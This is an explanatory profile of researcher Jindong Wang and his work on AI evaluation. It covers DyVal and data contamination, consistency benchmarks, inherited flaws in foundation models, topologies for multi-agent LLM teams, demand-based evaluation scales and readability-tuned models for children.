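GPT-4 and ChatGPT did almost equally well on easy arithmetic, but GPT-4 was clearly better at harder deduction. ChatGPT did no better than a coin toss at finding a route. Even so, both models beat the average of 82 human volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, on most of the hardest mathematics and logic tasks.

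Four other models scored zero on everything, including phi-1.5 and WizardMath, whose developers had reported excellent results on standard benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggested that contamination or poor training data might explain the contrast. But a model that guesses on true/false questions should get about half of them right, so a score of zero suggests that these models gave no usable answers, perhaps because they could not follow the instruction to put each answer between special brackets. The result is therefore weak evidence that they had memorised the older benchmarks.

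A more basic limit of fresh questions is that a developer can still prepare a model for them by training it on the same type of problem. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on problems generated by DyVal, it improved at those problems and also on six existing benchmarks. They rightly saw this as a second use for their method. A model trained this way still has to work out each answer on a dynamic test, but a high score may be weak evidence of how well it reasons about anything else.

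DyVal was also limited to problems that a program could build and solve. Zhu and colleagues had considered asking GPT-4 to turn their plain arithmetic problems into realistic stories, but decided against it because they could not easily check that the stories were correct. In January 2024 Zhu, Wang, Xie and two others accepted that risk with DyVal 2, which uses language models as "agents" to rewrite questions from existing benchmarks. One agent proposes a new version and another judges it. The rewritten questions test three abilities drawn from psychology: understanding language, solving problems and knowing the subject. Most models did worse on the new versions, according to *Papers*. DyVal 2 can cover a much wider range of subjects than DyVal, but its soundness depends on the judging agent's decisions.

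### Consistency in 2026

The 2023 scores describe models that are long out of date. In November 2026, researchers at Google tested newer models in a related way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model has to answer consistently across the variants and on repeated tries.

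The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be consistent, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Arithmetic explains part of the fall, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will answer four questions in a row correctly only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time.

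The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the remaining weaknesses differ from those Wang's group studied in 2023, when its tests used only text. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

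## Professor at William & Mary, from 2025

Wang joined the Department of Data Science at William & Mary in January 2025, after more than five years at Microsoft. He does not seem to have given a reason for the move in his recruitment notes or on his university profile. In *Professor Jindong Wang from William Mary is Recruiting Fully Funded PhD Students*, written while he was still at Microsoft, he listed his research directions as machine learning based on large models, the "philosophy of language models", and the overlap between AI and the social sciences. By late 2025 his group had two doctoral students and three remote interns.

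### Inherited flaws

Wang and Chen's textbook treats pretraining and fine-tuning as the foundation of modern transfer learning. The same process can transfer mistakes. Suppose a company trains a large model on captioned pictures from the web, and many of the captions call a bowl a mug. A shop then fine-tunes the model on a few thousand of its own correctly labelled photographs. The shop's app may still confuse mugs with bowls, and the shop cannot trace the fault because it has never seen the web data.

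*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024), which Wang co-authored at Microsoft, gave this problem its name. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, so a single flaw in the data can affect them all. The paper connects biased training data with failures in security, language understanding and the treatment of different cultures, among other areas. It also notes that developers have begun to train models on synthetic data, which other models produce.

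Cleaning the data by hand is impractical at this scale. *BA-LoRA* (2024) presents a fine-tuning method meant to reduce inherited bias, and adds that adapting a model to a new task can amplify the model's flaws. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach the model something new while suppressing some of what it already learned.

According to William & Mary, Google gave Wang an unrestricted $30,000 gift for "Robust Foundation Models", a project on this problem. He is looking for corrections that work without access to the original data, which the shop lacks. Wang said the work should make AI "more responsible and dependable".

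### Teams of agents

His other funded project concerns LLM agents, language models that each have a role in a larger job. One agent might plan a program, another write the code and a third test it. A team's "topology" is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. Like a DyVal problem, it can be drawn as points joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one agent's answer becomes part of another's input.

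In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, one central agent communicates with all the others, and a tree has several levels of command. In a fully connected team, every agent reads every other agent's messages, which shares the most information but uses the most resources.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), with Wang as corresponding author, argue in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that designers should fit the topology to the task. In their comparison, performance varied by up to 10% with the topology, and different tasks favoured different patterns. They also cite earlier work in which a fully connected team beat a chain on open-ended research questions. A poor choice of topology can also spread errors. For example, if the planner in a chain misunderstands the customer, the tester may check the program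 against the wrong request.

Trying every topology is impossible for all but the smallest teams. With n agents there are n(n − 1) possible arrows, and each is either present or absent, so the number of topologies is

2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

Three agents can be connected in 64 topologies, five in over a million and ten in about 10²⁷. Researchers have to run the whole team on the task to find out how well a topology works.

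Yang and colleagues therefore propose to divide the search into stages. A program would first select the agents, then pick a broad pattern such as a chain or a tree, and finally decide on the individual arrows. For the selection, they look for the team with the highest value of

U − (γ₁C₁ + γ₂C₂ + … + γₖCₖ)

Here U is the expected quality of the team's work, C is the cost of each agent and γ sets how much that cost matters. In an invented example, three agents produce work with a quality of 80 and each costs 5, for a value of 65. Adding a fourth agent raises the quality to 83 but brings the total cost to 20, so the value falls to 63.

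This position paper offers a research programme more than a finished method. The 10% figure is a reason to care about topology, but it does not show whether a program can predict the right topology for a new task. Wang's proposal to Amazon Web Services, "Structure Matters: Task-Optimized Topologies for LLM Agents", addresses that question. Amazon awarded him $70,000 in unrestricted funding and $30,000 in cloud computing credits. He described the aim as "to rethink how AI agents work together".

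### General scales for evaluation

Wang also had a small part in a much larger evaluation project. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which questions a model will get right. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Lexin Zhou was the first author and José Hernández-Orallo the corresponding author. The University of Cambridge led the study, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. Wang is listed twentieth of 26 authors in *Nature*, along with Xing Xie, his former colleague at Microsoft.

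The project starts from a weakness of ordinary benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. That average doesn't show which problems the model will fail, and is little help in predicting how it would do on a different mathematics test.

Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with written descriptions and three examples for every level. For example, a psychology question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

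The scale for unusual questions addresses data contamination, which had also led Wang's group to build DyVal. The scale for length addresses a different distortion. A test of ten easy sums is hard if it counts as correct only when all ten answers are right, even though none of them needs much mathematics.

GPT-4o rated the 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks because paying people to do it would have been very expensive. The researchers compared its ratings with levels that five people had agreed on for a sample. Agreement averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, though in the preprint they describe this figure as an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another.

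To build a model's ability profile, the researchers give it all the questions and then examine one scale at a time. For knowledge of natural science, they keep only questions on which no other demand is rated higher, so that most failures should come from a lack of science. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

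Here d is the demand of the question, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of success. The largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 1, a value chosen for simplicity, the model would answer about 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions correctly.

An ability therefore depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. The Llama model got 62% of these science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones to the test would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

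Comparing the two sets of numbers gives a rough prediction. In an example from the preprint, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is below the 4 required. For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a simple program, called an assessor, for each model, using each question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess.

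The table compares this assessor with two others that work from the question's text. AUROC is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better. All figures are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

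| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor trained on demand ratings distinguished successes from failures only as well as the fine-tuned Llama model, but its probabilities were more accurate. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model.

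The ratings held up better than the alternatives on new tasks. But when the researchers left whole benchmarks out of the training, the AUROC fell to 0.75, so the assessor ranked about one pair in four incorrectly. That is useful for deciding which model to try first, but too weak to rely on where a single mistake could be serious.

The profiles also suggested some reasons why models differ. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Several benchmarks measured something other than what their designers intended. For example, a Chinese civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also depended considerably on most of the other abilities.

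OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, got 84% of the questions right. The set had too few hard questions to find the limits of such models, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The scales have no upper end, so researchers can add harder questions without changing the old ratings. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the 18 scales to choose small sets of test questions, which reduces the cost of an evaluation. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, another of the study's authors hopes to extend the approach to propensities (what a model tends to do) for safety tests.

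### Classroom AI

Wang had a more central role in *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting language models to explain things at a level that children can follow. He was the corresponding author, and Jio Oh of the South Korean university KAIST did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia and William & Mary. Co-author James Evans of the University of Chicago had also worked on the agent paper.

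Telling a model to "answer for 3rd graders" usually produces text that is too difficult for them. Oh and colleagues instead fine-tuned six versions of GPT-4o mini, for levels from the first two years of school to adulthood. For training data, they had language models write roughly 550 questions on each of 54 subjects. Llama 3.1 then answered each question in 54 ways, for different combinations of target age and maximum sentence length.

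Many of these answers missed their target level, so the researchers sorted them by level using seven standard readability formulas, which estimate a text's difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. The formulas often give different levels, so the researchers put them into three groups and took one level from each, choosing the lowest when the formulas in a group differed. They then assigned each answer the level that at least two groups shared, or the middle level if all three differed.

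Suppose one group is split between grades 3–4 and grades 5–6, another votes for grades 5–6, and the last is split between grades 5–6 and grades 7–9. The votes are then 3–4, 5–6 and 5–6, so the answer goes into the training set for grades 5–6.

The fine-tuned models hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than a model that was only given instructions about the grade. Their accuracy on school science questions stayed close to that of the original model. The gain in readability is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same seven formulas to choose the training answers and to score the results. The fine-tuned models also did better on an eighth formula that was kept out of the training, but it measures much the same thing.

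The survey is better evidence. In one part, 108 people read six answers to the same question and matched each to a level. On average, they placed every answer less than one level away from the intended one. The abstract gives a total of 208 participants, but the two surveys had 108 and 120, so perhaps 20 people took part in both.

However, most of the participants were university students. They could judge which answer looked easiest, but nobody tested whether a seven-year-old learned anything from it. One participant gave a clearly written answer about computer networking the lowest mark for comprehensibility because young children would "struggle with the concept itself". The researchers accept that their method simplifies the language but that some ideas remain difficult even in short sentences.

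### Roles and standing

Wang is an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. He is also an area chair for several of the main machine-learning conferences, including ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, where he oversees the review of a group of submissions. He taught tutorials at AAAI and CVPR in 2025.

The University of Virginia's AIML Seminar scheduled a talk by Wang for 11 March 2026. The biography in its listing gives him more than 23,000 citations and an h-index of 54, meaning that 54 of his papers have at least 54 citations each. His recruitment note from before the move listed over 14,000 citations. The biography also mentions support from NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft and William & Mary, in addition to the Amazon and Google awards, and his place in the Future of Life Institute's network of professors.
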